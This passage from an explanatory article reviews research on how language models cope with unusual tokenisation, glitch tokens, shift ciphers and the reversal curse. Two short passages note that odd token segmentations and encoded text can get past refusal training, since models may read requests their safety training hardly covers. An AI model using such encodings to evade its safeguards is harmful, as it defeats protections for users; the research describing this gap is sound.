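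They tested both halves of this explanation on Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 common words. In the first test, the models had to repeat a word given as single characters and correct any typos. The base model was right 90.8 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0 per cent, so the base model evidently recognised the words. In the second test, the models saw a correctly spelt word in single characters and a real misspelling in canonical tokens, and had to pick the misspelt one. The base model scored 48.2 per cent and the instruction-tuned model 55.8 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

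The second result fits the explanation but doesn't quite prove it. A score near 50 per cent means that a model can't distinguish an odd segmentation from a typo, but it doesn't show that the model mistakes one for the other. The instruction-tuned model's score of 55.8 per cent on 500 words is also slightly better than guessing, so it may have been partly able to distinguish them.

To find out which part of fine-tuning produces the robustness, Zheng and colleagues trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on requests and responses, then repeated the training with one change at a time. The unchanged procedure gave a spelling score of 0.786 on character-level requests. (Correct but uncommon words count as errors, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of the words were misspelt.)

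Computing the loss on the request as well as the response made little difference to the model's robustness. The model also stayed robust when the words "Question" and "Answer" replaced the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. But when nothing separated the request from the response, the spelling score fell to 0.07.

A separator alone wasn't enough either. Another version trained the model only on responses, each cut in two, with the first part in place of the request and the rest as the answer. The examples still used the template, but the second part now continued the first, and the spelling score was only 0.181. The model apparently needs training on many examples in which an answer follows a request without continuing its style, with a marker between the two.

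These experiments used one small model and one dataset, and the spelling score measures fluent writing, which is easier to achieve than a correct answer. Still, they give fairly clear evidence of why the base models produce gibberish. The unfamiliar tokens make the request look misspelt, but the models repeat the apparent misspellings in their replies because next-token prediction trained them to continue the text they are given.

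### Where to cut a long number

If a model can read other segmentations, some may suit a task better than the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues found several such tasks for Llama-3.1-8B. Character-level segmentation raised its accuracy at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6 to 82.9 per cent. It also helped with counting letters and with finding words whose initials spell a given acronym. The largest gain was on sums, where the new segmentation still grouped digits in threes but placed the boundaries between groups differently.

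Llama 3.1's tokeniser cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. People put commas in large numbers by counting from the right, which gives 1, 000, 000. One of the test questions was 8492079913 + 4877278482:

| Cut from | First number | Second number | Value of one unit in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left | 849, 207, 991, 3 | 487, 727, 848, 2 | 10⁷, 10⁴, 10, 1 |
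| The right | 8, 492, 079, 913 | 4, 877, 278, 482 | 10⁹, 10⁶, 10³, 1 |

Written out, the first number is either of these sums:

$$849 \times 10^7 + 207 \times 10^4 + 991 \times 10 + 3$$

$$8 \times 1000^3 + 492 \times 1000^2 + 79 \times 1000 + 913$$

Only the second sum uses powers of a thousand. When the cuts start from the left, the value of a group depends on the length of the whole number. In a number with *n* digits, the *k*-th complete group is multiplied by 10^(*n*−3*k*), which is a power of a thousand only if *n* is a multiple of three. Adding a digit to the end of the number would multiply the value of the group 849 by ten. When the cuts start from the right, the last group always represents ones, the group before it thousands, and the group before that millions, however long the number is.

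Both numbers in this example have ten digits, so their groups do line up with each other even when cut from the left. The trouble comes with the answer. Adding from the last group back and carrying where necessary gives these columns:

- 3 + 2 = 5
- 991 + 848 = 1839, so write 839 and carry 1
- 207 + 727 + 1 = 935
- 849 + 487 = 1336

Together they make 13369358395, which is correct. But the tokeniser would cut this eleven-digit number into 133, 693, 583 and 95. The 6 in 693 comes from the column that gave 1336, and the 93 comes from the column that gave 935, so the model can't get 693 by adding any one pair of groups. If the tokeniser cuts from the right instead, the columns give 13, 369, 358 and 395, which are also the groups it cuts the answer into.

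Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. It answered 36.5 per cent correctly with the digits grouped into tokens as usual, and 70.2 per cent with the digits grouped from the right. The model was told to give only the result, so it couldn't write out its working. A model that can write out its working may depend less on how the digits are grouped.

It is less clear how the new groups help. They appeared only in the question, and since models tend to write canonical tokens, Llama may still have had to write the answer as 133, 693, 583, 95. If so, the new groups helped it read the numbers rather than write the result. One plausible reason is that a group's place value no longer depends on the number's length. Another is that the model had already learned to read groups in these positions from the many numbers with commas in its training text.

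### Languages other than English

Tokeniser vocabularies contain many whole English words, while words in many other languages are split into several tokens before anyone tampers with them. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, from July 2026, repeated the test in 27 languages, using six tasks and three instruction-tuned models.

With random segmentation, Llama-3.1-8B scored an average of 23.8 per cent below its canonical score, Qwen3-8B 11.4 per cent below and Gemma-3-12B 9.9 per cent below. With single-character tokens, the losses were 41.0, 16.1 and 20.9 per cent respectively. In the mainly English tests by Zheng and colleagues, the same Llama model lost about 12 per cent with random segmentation. The tasks were different, so the two Llama figures for random segmentation aren't strictly comparable, but a twofold difference is hard to attribute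 to the tasks alone.

English held up especially well in the multilingual tests. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on English science questions stayed close to its canonical level however finely the text was cut, while it fell much further in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. The amount of training text probably matters here, and so does the number of tokens into which the tokeniser normally cuts a word. For English science questions under random segmentation, the study estimated that one more canonical token per word cuts the odds of a correct answer to about a third. In Basque and Italian, the same increase would reduce the odds by only about 13 per cent. The study doesn't separate the effect of tokens per word from other causes, such as how much text in each language the model was trained on.

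A language can seem robust to random segmentation only because its tokens can hardly be split any further. Qwen's tokeniser already splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 possible segmentations, compared with roughly 10⁶⁰ for Gemma's. Random segmentation lowered Qwen's score on Gujarati science questions from 54.3 to 52.6 per cent, and Gemma's from 60.8 to 56.6. The study left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of its main comparison for this reason.

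A finer segmentation is also longer, and the extra length might itself cause the errors. The study tested this with segmentations that had almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one. It concludes that the loss largely persists, but when the segmentation was at most 5 per cent longer, accuracy fell by only about 3 points on average across 24 languages. English accuracy barely changed (88.0 to 87.9 per cent), while Hungarian fell from 78.9 to 71.1. Random segmentations of any length lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Qwen3-8B, the model that the near-equal-length scores appear to come from. Different cuts alone can therefore lower accuracy substantially in some languages, but length, or the greater distance from the canonical form that comes with it, seems to account for a good part of the average loss.

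The results also give only mixed support to the idea that writing an answer helps a model recover. Llama and Qwen lost more on a set of maths problems with written answers than on most of the multiple-choice tests. But when text was split into single characters, Gemma lost less on both written-answer tasks than on any multiple-choice test. The type of answer probably matters less than what the task requires.

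Random segmentation hurt larger models somewhat less. On the maths problems, the loss was 21.1 per cent for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, 19.9 per cent for the one with 8 billion and 16.2 per cent for the one with 14 billion. It is an open question whether the loss would almost disappear in the far larger commercial models.

Training on varied segmentations raised accuracy but did not reduce the relative loss from random segmentation. The study fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, each repeated 30 times in a range of segmentations. Average accuracy across the languages rose from 78.3 to 81.8 per cent for canonical text and from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent for random segmentation, a useful gain that carried over from English to other languages. The relative loss was 8.5 per cent before training and 8.6 per cent after. Training on 30 identical canonical copies of each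 question instead raised the two scores almost as much, to 81.2 and 73.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from extra training on the task. A much larger training run, or one earlier in a model's development, might do more.

### Tokens that the model barely knows

A model can only make sense of an odd segmentation if it has learned the pieces, and most vocabularies contain a few tokens, called glitch tokens, that the model hasn't learned. An early example was " davidjl", which is a single token in GPT-4's vocabulary, including the leading space. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* describes how the model read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when told to repeat it. The token may come from the name of a Reddit user who had posted more than 160,000 times in a forum devoted to counting.

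Under-trained tokens can arise because developers build the tokeniser before training the model, often on different text. A string that is frequent in the tokeniser's text gets its own token, but if the model's training text hardly contains it, the model has almost no chance to learn what the token means. BPE also keeps the intermediate tokens from its merges. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) gives the example of " TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary, an intermediate step towards " TheNitromeFan". Once the longer token exists, the shorter one seldom appears by itself.

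Training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the training text. If it never occurs, the embedding keeps its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which multiplies the learned values by a number slightly below 1 at each step. If that number is 0.9999, the embedding shrinks to 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.005 per cent, of its original size after 100,000 steps. When the token later appears in an input, the rest of the network receives a vector that contains almost no information about the text.

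This gives a way to find such tokens without trying them all. In models with separate tables for input and output, Land and Bartolo looked for input embeddings with an unusually small length. Some models use one table for both, and there they relied on another effect. At each step, training also lowers the probability of tokens that are not the next one, which pushes all the unused tokens in a similar direction. They therefore averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, and measured how far each token's embedding *e* points away from this average *u*:

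$$d = 1 - \frac{e \cdot u}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

A value near 0 means the two point the same way, so the token is suspicious. Land and Bartolo then prompted the model to repeat the 2 per cent most suspicious tokens, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 per cent in every prompt. For one OLMo model, they also tested the whole vocabulary of nearly 50,000 tokens and confirmed 191. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens had already found 175 of these.

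The embeddings are less reliable as evidence about what a model was trained on. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) drew conclusions from them about OpenAI's secret training text, but a reader objected that many factors affect an embedding's length and that the argument assumes a particular kind of weight decay. OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could check their method against it, and they found a strong correlation with how often each token occurred.

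Their counts for different models also support the explanation that such tokens arise when the tokeniser's training text doesn't match the model's. GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser and model were built from the same dataset, had 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo, which used that tokeniser with other training text, had 178. Such tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary across the models they tested.

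Recent open models still have trouble with some of their tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash, and reports that 12 to 20 per cent are glitch tokens. But it counts a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it *or* give its length, and spelling and counting are hard for models even with ordinary words. Counting only failures to repeat the token lowers the figure for Qwen3.8-27B from 11.9 to 6.8 per cent.

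Even this probably overstates the number of under-trained tokens. Tang and colleagues found that 9.1 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary failed their repetition test. Land and Bartolo confirmed only about 0.4 per cent as under-trained in its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of that gap must come from differences between the tests. Tang and colleagues required the model to copy each token exactly, and they included tokens that hold only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo left out.

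There is less evidence on closed models. Tang and colleagues say Claude Opus 5 is affected, but the post they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), seems to describe a different behaviour. The user's prompt refers to text below it that isn't there, and the model apparently writes the missing text itself, much as a base model would.

Tang and colleagues' repair method shows that a model can often process a string correctly even when it fails on the single token for that string. In their example, a model given "fortawesome" as one token described a game about building forts, but when a space split the name in two, it correctly described an icon library. Their program keeps the text unchanged and replaces the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same characters. This repaired 85 per cent of the tokens on average, and 82 per cent of those that the model couldn't repeat.

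How a glitch token is split matters a great deal. Splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54 per cent of them in the three models where the researchers tried it, so they searched for the best segmentation of each token separately. They also tried deleting the merges that produce glitch tokens, but this made things worse overall. In Qwen3.8-27B, the tokeniser forms the glitch token *rastructure* as a step in building the normal token *Infrastructure*. Without that merge, the longer word breaks into three pieces that the model handles badly.

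Models often still understand a request when its text is split into different tokens, but they may no longer refuse a harmful one. Zheng and colleagues note separate research in which unusual segmentations led models to give unsafe answers.

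## Decoding shift ciphers: common and rare text

Splitting a sentence into different tokens leaves its characters unchanged, but a cipher replaces them according to a rule. A shift cipher, one of the simplest kinds, moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, returning to *a* after *z*. "Feed the cat" becomes "Gffe uif dbu" with a shift of 1 and "Ihhg wkh fdw" with a shift of 3. Decoding moves each letter back by the same number of places. The procedure is the same for every shift and message, and there is only one right answer.

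A program written to decode shift ciphers works equally well on every message. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that language models would not, because they are trained to predict the next word of Internet text. The researchers expected models to do better on tasks that are common in such text. They also expected models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if its likelihood has no bearing on whether it is correct. They expected the likelihood of the input to matter too, but less.

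McCoy and colleagues predict only that some shifts and some messages are harder for a model than others, not that any are impossible.

### Common shifts and likely sentences

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all 25 possible shifts. They told the models which shift to use, showed them one example and asked for the decoded sentence directly. They also estimated how often each shift occurs in C4, a large public collection of web text. The most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common than 12.

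GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. With every other shift, it decoded fewer than 3 per cent. It scored only 2 per cent with a shift of 2, which a person who could undo shifts of 1 and 3 would have no trouble with. GPT-3.5 decoded 21 per cent with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

Frequency in C4 doesn't fully explain GPT-4's results, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, may contain a different mix of forum posts and explanations of ciphers.

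Results on sorting tasks support the role of frequency. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32 per cent into reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending and 80 per cent on descending.

To test the second prediction, McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and varied the sentences. They took 100 sentences from a news site, then used another language model to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones. Each new word had the same number of letters and tokens as the old one. For the least likely set, they shuffled the words of these altered sentences, except the first and the last.

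| Likelihood | Example |
|---|---|
| High | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
| Medium | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
| Low | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences and 13 per cent of the unlikely ones. The encoded versions were about equally improbable in all three sets, so the difference must come from how likely the decoded sentences were, not from the encoded text.

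The same thing happens in tasks unrelated to ciphers. GPT-4 correctly put a reversed list of words back in order 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restate the idea in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, citing GPT-4's accuracy at counting the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

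As McCoy and colleagues expected, the likelihood of the input had a smaller effect than the likelihood of the output. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences instead of decoding them, it got 21 per cent of the likely sentences right and 11 per cent of the unlikely ones.

### Why a likely word can beat the right one

Bayes' rule explains why likelihood can matter in a task with a single right answer. The probability that an input and an answer occur together can be written in two ways:

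$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{input})\; p(\text{input}) = p(\text{input} \mid \text{answer})\; p(\text{answer})$$

Dividing by p(input), which is the same for every candidate answer, gives

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto p(\text{input} \mid \text{answer})\; p(\text{answer})$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the input fits a candidate answer. The second, the prior, is the probability of that answer before anyone looks at the input.

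If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the likelihood would be 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, and the prior would make no difference. But a trained network learns the cipher only approximately, so several candidates have a likelihood above zero and the prior helps determine the answer.

One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" With a shift of 13, *owl* becomes *bjy* and *own* becomes *bja*, so the encoded sentence ends in *bjy*. The rest of the sentence is the same for both candidates, which leaves only the last word to compare. The probabilities below are invented for illustration:

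| Last word | Prior | Chance of *bjy* if this is the word | Product | Share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 92% |
| owl | 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.00045 | 8% |

The letters favour *owl* by 90 to 1, but the prior favours *own* by 1,000 to 1, so *own* wins by about 11 to 1. Suppose the model now learns the cipher better, and the chance of confusing the two words falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The product for *own* drops to 0.00005, and *owl* wins with a probability of 90 per cent, even though the prior hasn't changed. The two effects are linked because a common task gives the model more practice, which sharpens the likelihood and reduces the prior's influence on the answer.

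GPT-4 answered "own". McCoy and colleagues had replaced one word in each likely sentence with an improbable one that differed by at most two letters. Both models gave the more plausible word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded *otters* as *others* and a *beige* responsibility as a *big* responsibility.

If a model has learned almost nothing about a cipher, the likelihood is about the same for every answer, so its output depends almost entirely on the prior. GPT-4's answers for a shift of 10 largely fit this pattern. Many were well-known sayings, and one was the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. On average, the answers for this shift were 68.4 single-character edits away from the right answer, compared with 3.4 for a shift of 13.

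Some errors can be explained only if the prior is the probability of an answer given the whole prompt, including the instructions. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "This decision" as "This decryption", although *decryption* is generally a much rarer word than *decision*. The discussion of ciphers in the prompt had made related words more likely.

McCoy and colleagues argue that Bayes' rule describes the problem, and that a network that has learned to solve it well will tend to behave as if it computed these two factors separately. They don't claim that it actually does so.

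Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure such a prior directly. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters carry no information about the shift, so a model without preferences would give each of the 26 options (0 to 25) the same probability. For each string, they recorded the logarithm of every option's probability relative to a reference option, and treated it as a fixed preference plus noise:

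$$y_{i,k} = u_k + \text{noise}$$

Here *i* is the string, *k* the shift and *u<sub>k</sub>* the model's preference for that shift, which they estimated from all the strings together.

All three models clearly preferred certain shifts, but their preferences differed. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one shift, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may reflect Caesar's shift of 3, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its preferences more widely. This is good evidence that models favour some answers with nothing in the input to support them. It does not measure how well they decode, and since the answers are numbers, part of the preference may be for certain numbers in general.

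### How much the tokeniser explains

Ciphers also produce unusual tokens. *Gffe* is not a word, so the tokeniser splits it into small pieces. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that a shift cipher multiplied the number of tokens by 2.48. The tokeniser is therefore a possible cause of the decoding errors, as it is for errors in letter counting.

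Several results suggest that this is not the main cause. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, both models got more than 99 per cent right, though spelling a word out is easier than counting its letters in one step. The same effect appears when models put words in order, which requires no knowledge of letters. The medium-likelihood sentences also had the same number of tokens as the likely ones.

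Another simple cipher reverses the alphabet, so that *a* becomes *z* and *b* becomes *y*. Like the shift cipher, it replaces each letter with one fixed other letter, and it multiplied the number of tokens by 2.44, almost exactly as much as the shift cipher did. If the tokens were the problem, models should find the two ciphers about equally hard.

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested both in *CipherBank*. They showed each model three sentences with their encoded versions and asked it to work out the rule and decode a new text. The texts averaged 134 characters, and an answer with even one wrong character was marked wrong.

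| Model | Shift of 13 | Reversed alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.2% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 46.2% | 68.3% |
| o1 | 59.9% | 79.0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o could often decode the shift cipher but almost never the reversed alphabet. The gap is too large for the tokeniser to explain, but practice can explain it, since the shift cipher is more common in training text. Frequency doesn't explain the last two rows, where OpenAI's reasoning models did better on the rarer cipher. How often a model has seen a rule in training seems to matter less once the model can work out the rule and apply it letter by letter.

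The tokeniser may cause some of the remaining errors. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 five times to encode the nonsense words "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, which gives "udnler coptzh". All five answers were wrong, four of them only because two neighbouring letters were swapped, as in "udnelr". R1 could get every letter right in its reasoning and still fail to put them together. The final answer joins letters into longer tokens, and models represent the order of the letters in a token less well than which letters it contains. That could produce this kind of error, though five attempts at one query are weak evidence.

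### Does reasoning remove the effect?

All of GPT-4's scores above come from answers without written reasoning. McCoy and colleagues also let the models work through the letters one at a time. Decoding accuracy rose a great deal, but GPT-4 still did better with a shift of 13 than with neighbouring shifts, and better on likely sentences than on unlikely ones.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, looked more closely at what this written reasoning consists of. They used seven-letter strings of exactly two tokens, so the number of tokens in the answer could not affect the comparison. The strings ranged from ordinary words such as *mariner* to nonsense such as *xcbrouw*. GPT-4 got almost nothing right at most shifts when it answered directly, and 32 per cent on average when it reasoned letter by letter. Three things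 affected its accuracy:

- The probability of the answer mattered most visibly, moving accuracy from 26 to 70 per cent.
- Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again from 20 to 25. This makes sense if the model sometimes counts forward, because moving one letter forward undoes a shift of 25. Each extra step is another chance of a mistake.
- Accuracy jumped at 13, although 13 needs the most steps of all when a model can count in either direction. That points to memorisation.

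Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model behaved similarly. Prabhakar and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same puzzle with numbers in place of letters, and its answers were nearly perfect, so it could evidently do the arithmetic. With letters, its answers also depended on its knowledge of the alphabet and its expectations about words, and it mixed real calculation with memory and guessing.

OpenAI trained o1, released as a preview in September 2024, specifically to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the earlier tests on it. On shift ciphers, o1 decoded 47 per cent of the least likely sentences and 92 per cent of the most likely. It did far better than GPT-4, but the gap between likely and unlikely sentences was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

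OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports its length, which gives a second measure of difficulty. In all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues compared likely and unlikely answers, o1 used more tokens on the unlikely ones. It also used far more on rare versions of some tasks, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. It formed words from the first letters of the words in a list with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent, but used many more tokens on the second task.

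The effect of task frequency did shrink. o1 scored about the same with shifts of 12 and 13 when the sentences were likely, but did better with 13 when they were less likely. Sorting followed the same pattern, with the advantage of alphabetical over reverse alphabetical order reappearing when every word in the list began with *i*. A model that scores near 100 per cent on an easy test may therefore still be affected by task frequency.

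Musawi and Lu's benchmark of Caesar ciphers, another name for shift ciphers, compares real words with nonsense. These are GPT-4o's decoding results, each based on 25 texts. The model listed the letters one by one before answering, though it was not required to.

| Shift | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

A shift of 3, the one Caesar used, is the easiest for GPT-4o to decode when the text is English, but not when it is nonsense. Musawi and Lu conclude that the model has memorised what some English words look like with that shift, which would explain why the advantage disappears when the text has no familiar words. The large gap between English and nonsense at shifts of 6 and 9 seems to come more from the prior, since text with those shifts is rare and the model has had less chance to memorise it.

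The prior can interfere with the reasoning itself, as results from two reasoning models show. QwQ-32B often treated its decoded text as doubtful because it was nonsense, and kept checking until it reached the token limit without giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 decoded the one nonsense message that Musawi and Lu gave it, but only after generating long passages of doubt about whether the result made sense in English. This fits one of the explanations that McCoy and colleagues propose for o1, that a model choosing between lines of reasoning may favour those that end in a plausible answer. That is a sensible check in ordinary use, but it hinders decoding when the only right answer is implausible.

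### Newer models and tools

Reasoning models from 2026 are much stronger than o1 and may well decode a single sentence without error. Longer messages are harder to decode without error. A model that gets each character right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, decodes a 134-character text correctly only 0.99<sup>134</sup> = 26 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per character, the figure is 87 per cent.

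*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a limit of this kind in GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet. It tested them without tools on long tasks that require exact answers, such as arithmetic problems. Accuracy was high for short sequences and fell sharply beyond a certain length. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that longer reasoning helps with such tasks only up to a point and then makes the results worse. Its argument covers tasks where each step depends on the last, such as tracking the state of a program. In a shift cipher, by contrast, a mistake in one letter doesn't affect the next, so these results suggest that there is a limit for ciphers but don't show where it is.

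The stronger objection is that models can use tools. A few lines of code can decode any shift cipher, however unlikely the hidden sentence is. When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a function and also give the answer, the code was correct every time they ran it, for both English and nonsense, but the model's own answers were no better than usual. A model that can run its own code should therefore be able to avoid nearly all of these errors, and McCoy and colleagues mention this as a possible remedy.

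But the model has to use the tool. After GPT-4 had failed at fifteen tasks, including decoding with a shift of 10, McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate their difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time. A model that underestimates a task this badly may not write code for it. It also has to copy the result faithfully, and models asked to repeat a sentence with a typo have often corrected the typo. So tools can remove the effect from the decoding step, but the model's habits still influence whether it uses a tool and how accurately it copies the result.

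### What sets the limit on reading

A model can understand a message without decoding it perfectly. The prior that turns *owl* into *own* also corrects misread letters in ordinary sentences, because the likely word there is usually the right one. Scores that require every character to match therefore understate how much of an encoded message a model can follow.

Models still can't read some encodings. In *CipherBank*, no model decoded more than 7.3 per cent of texts in a cipher whose shift changes from letter to letter according to a keyword. *Rashid* (2026) tested its model on text in an unknown language, encoded with an unknown letter substitution, and the model was far from able to decode it. It consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, which is again what we would expect from the prior.

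Pretraining and reasoning ability set this limit. Pretraining determines which ciphers a model has seen and which answers it treats as probable, and reasoning lets it apply rules it has rarely or never practised. Refusal training does not make a model less able to decode a message. This makes mismatched generalisation possible, since a model may be able to read a request in a form that its refusal training hardly covers.

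Each generation of models can also decode more. GPT-4 decoded 13 per cent of the unlikely sentences, and o1 decoded 47 per cent. GPT-4o could read almost nothing written in the reversed alphabet, while o1 could read most of it. Gains like these come from general improvements in reasoning, so a model can get better at reading encoded requests even if nobody has added such requests to its refusal training data.

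## Facts learned in one direction: the reversal curse

A model's accuracy on ciphers depends on how common the task and its answer are in training text. Its accuracy on facts also depends on the order in which that text presents the parts of each fact. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that supplies B and asks for A.

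### Invented celebrities and real ones

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that no model could have seen before, so they had GPT-4 invent them. One was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In one set of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and in a second set of 30 it always came after. A third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such sentences can be turned round. Every fact appeared in 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all three sets, then tested it on the first two with new wordings. These are the results for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters:

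| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly instead of a name.

A model that scores zero could still have partial knowledge, so Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probabilities were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, or about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000. None of the twelve runs, which covered four model sizes, showed a significant difference, and in eleven of them the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one.

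In the test on real people, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It succeeded 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for 33 per cent of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. The paper compares 79 per cent with 33 per cent, but this understates the gap because the second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had correctly identified in the first. On those pairs, its score from child to parent was 100 per cent by construction.

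This test is less controlled than the first, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training text and the model's further training may have taught it to avoid identifying private individuals. Base models from the Llama 1 family, which had no such further training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the training text seldom mentions the parent first.

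### Two probabilities, only one of them trained

Write A for "Daphne Barrington" and B for "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The two questions depend on different probabilities:

$$p(B \mid \text{“A is”}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(A \mid \text{“B is”})$$

Suppose that the probability of the description given the name and the probability of the name given the description both start at 1 in 35,000. Training on "A is B", where A is the name and B is the description, raises the first probability to 0.9, so its contribution to the loss falls from 10.5 to 0.1. The second would also contribute 10.5, but only in a sentence that puts the description first. The training data contains no such sentence for this fact, so the loss never includes that term, and reducing the loss does not require the second probability to rise.

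A reader knows that "A is B" and "B is A" state the same fact, but they are different texts, and a model can expect one and not the other without violating Bayes' rule. Berglund and colleagues argue that a good learner would learn that the two are equivalent from ordinary text, where writers often give a fact in both orders. They suggest that training on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would help only with some later text, and the loss on the current sentence doesn't reflect that benefit.

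The tokeniser has little to do with this failure. The names are the same in both orders, and the models could produce them when the question followed the trained order.

A model also shouldn't reverse every sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid statement. For example, Tom Cruise is an actor, but he isn't the only right answer to "Who is an actor?"

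### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples, then stated each invented fact in one order and asked for it in the other. Every size of the model was right every time, except the smallest, with 350 million parameters, which scored 96.7 per cent in one of the two directions. When both A and B are in the input, the model can start from either and find the other. When it has to recall the fact from its weights, it has only B to start from, and training has stored no link from B to A.

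Newer models still show a gap in recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 could recall 82.9 per cent of facts in the direct order and 74 per cent in reverse. Of the models in that study, only Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no drop. GPT-5's gap is far smaller than the one GPT-4 showed on questions about celebrities and their parents, but the questions were different. Larger training sets also contain more facts in both orders, which can hide the effect without removing it. Rare facts may still appear in only one order, so Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, expect the problem to persist even with the whole internet as training data.

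In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it, but this doesn't follow, because a model can answer these questions using only the forward link. If Tom Cruise is among the options, it can recall his mother from his name and check whether she is the person named in the question. A model that reasons before answering might do the same with candidates it generates.

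### Restoring the reverse direction

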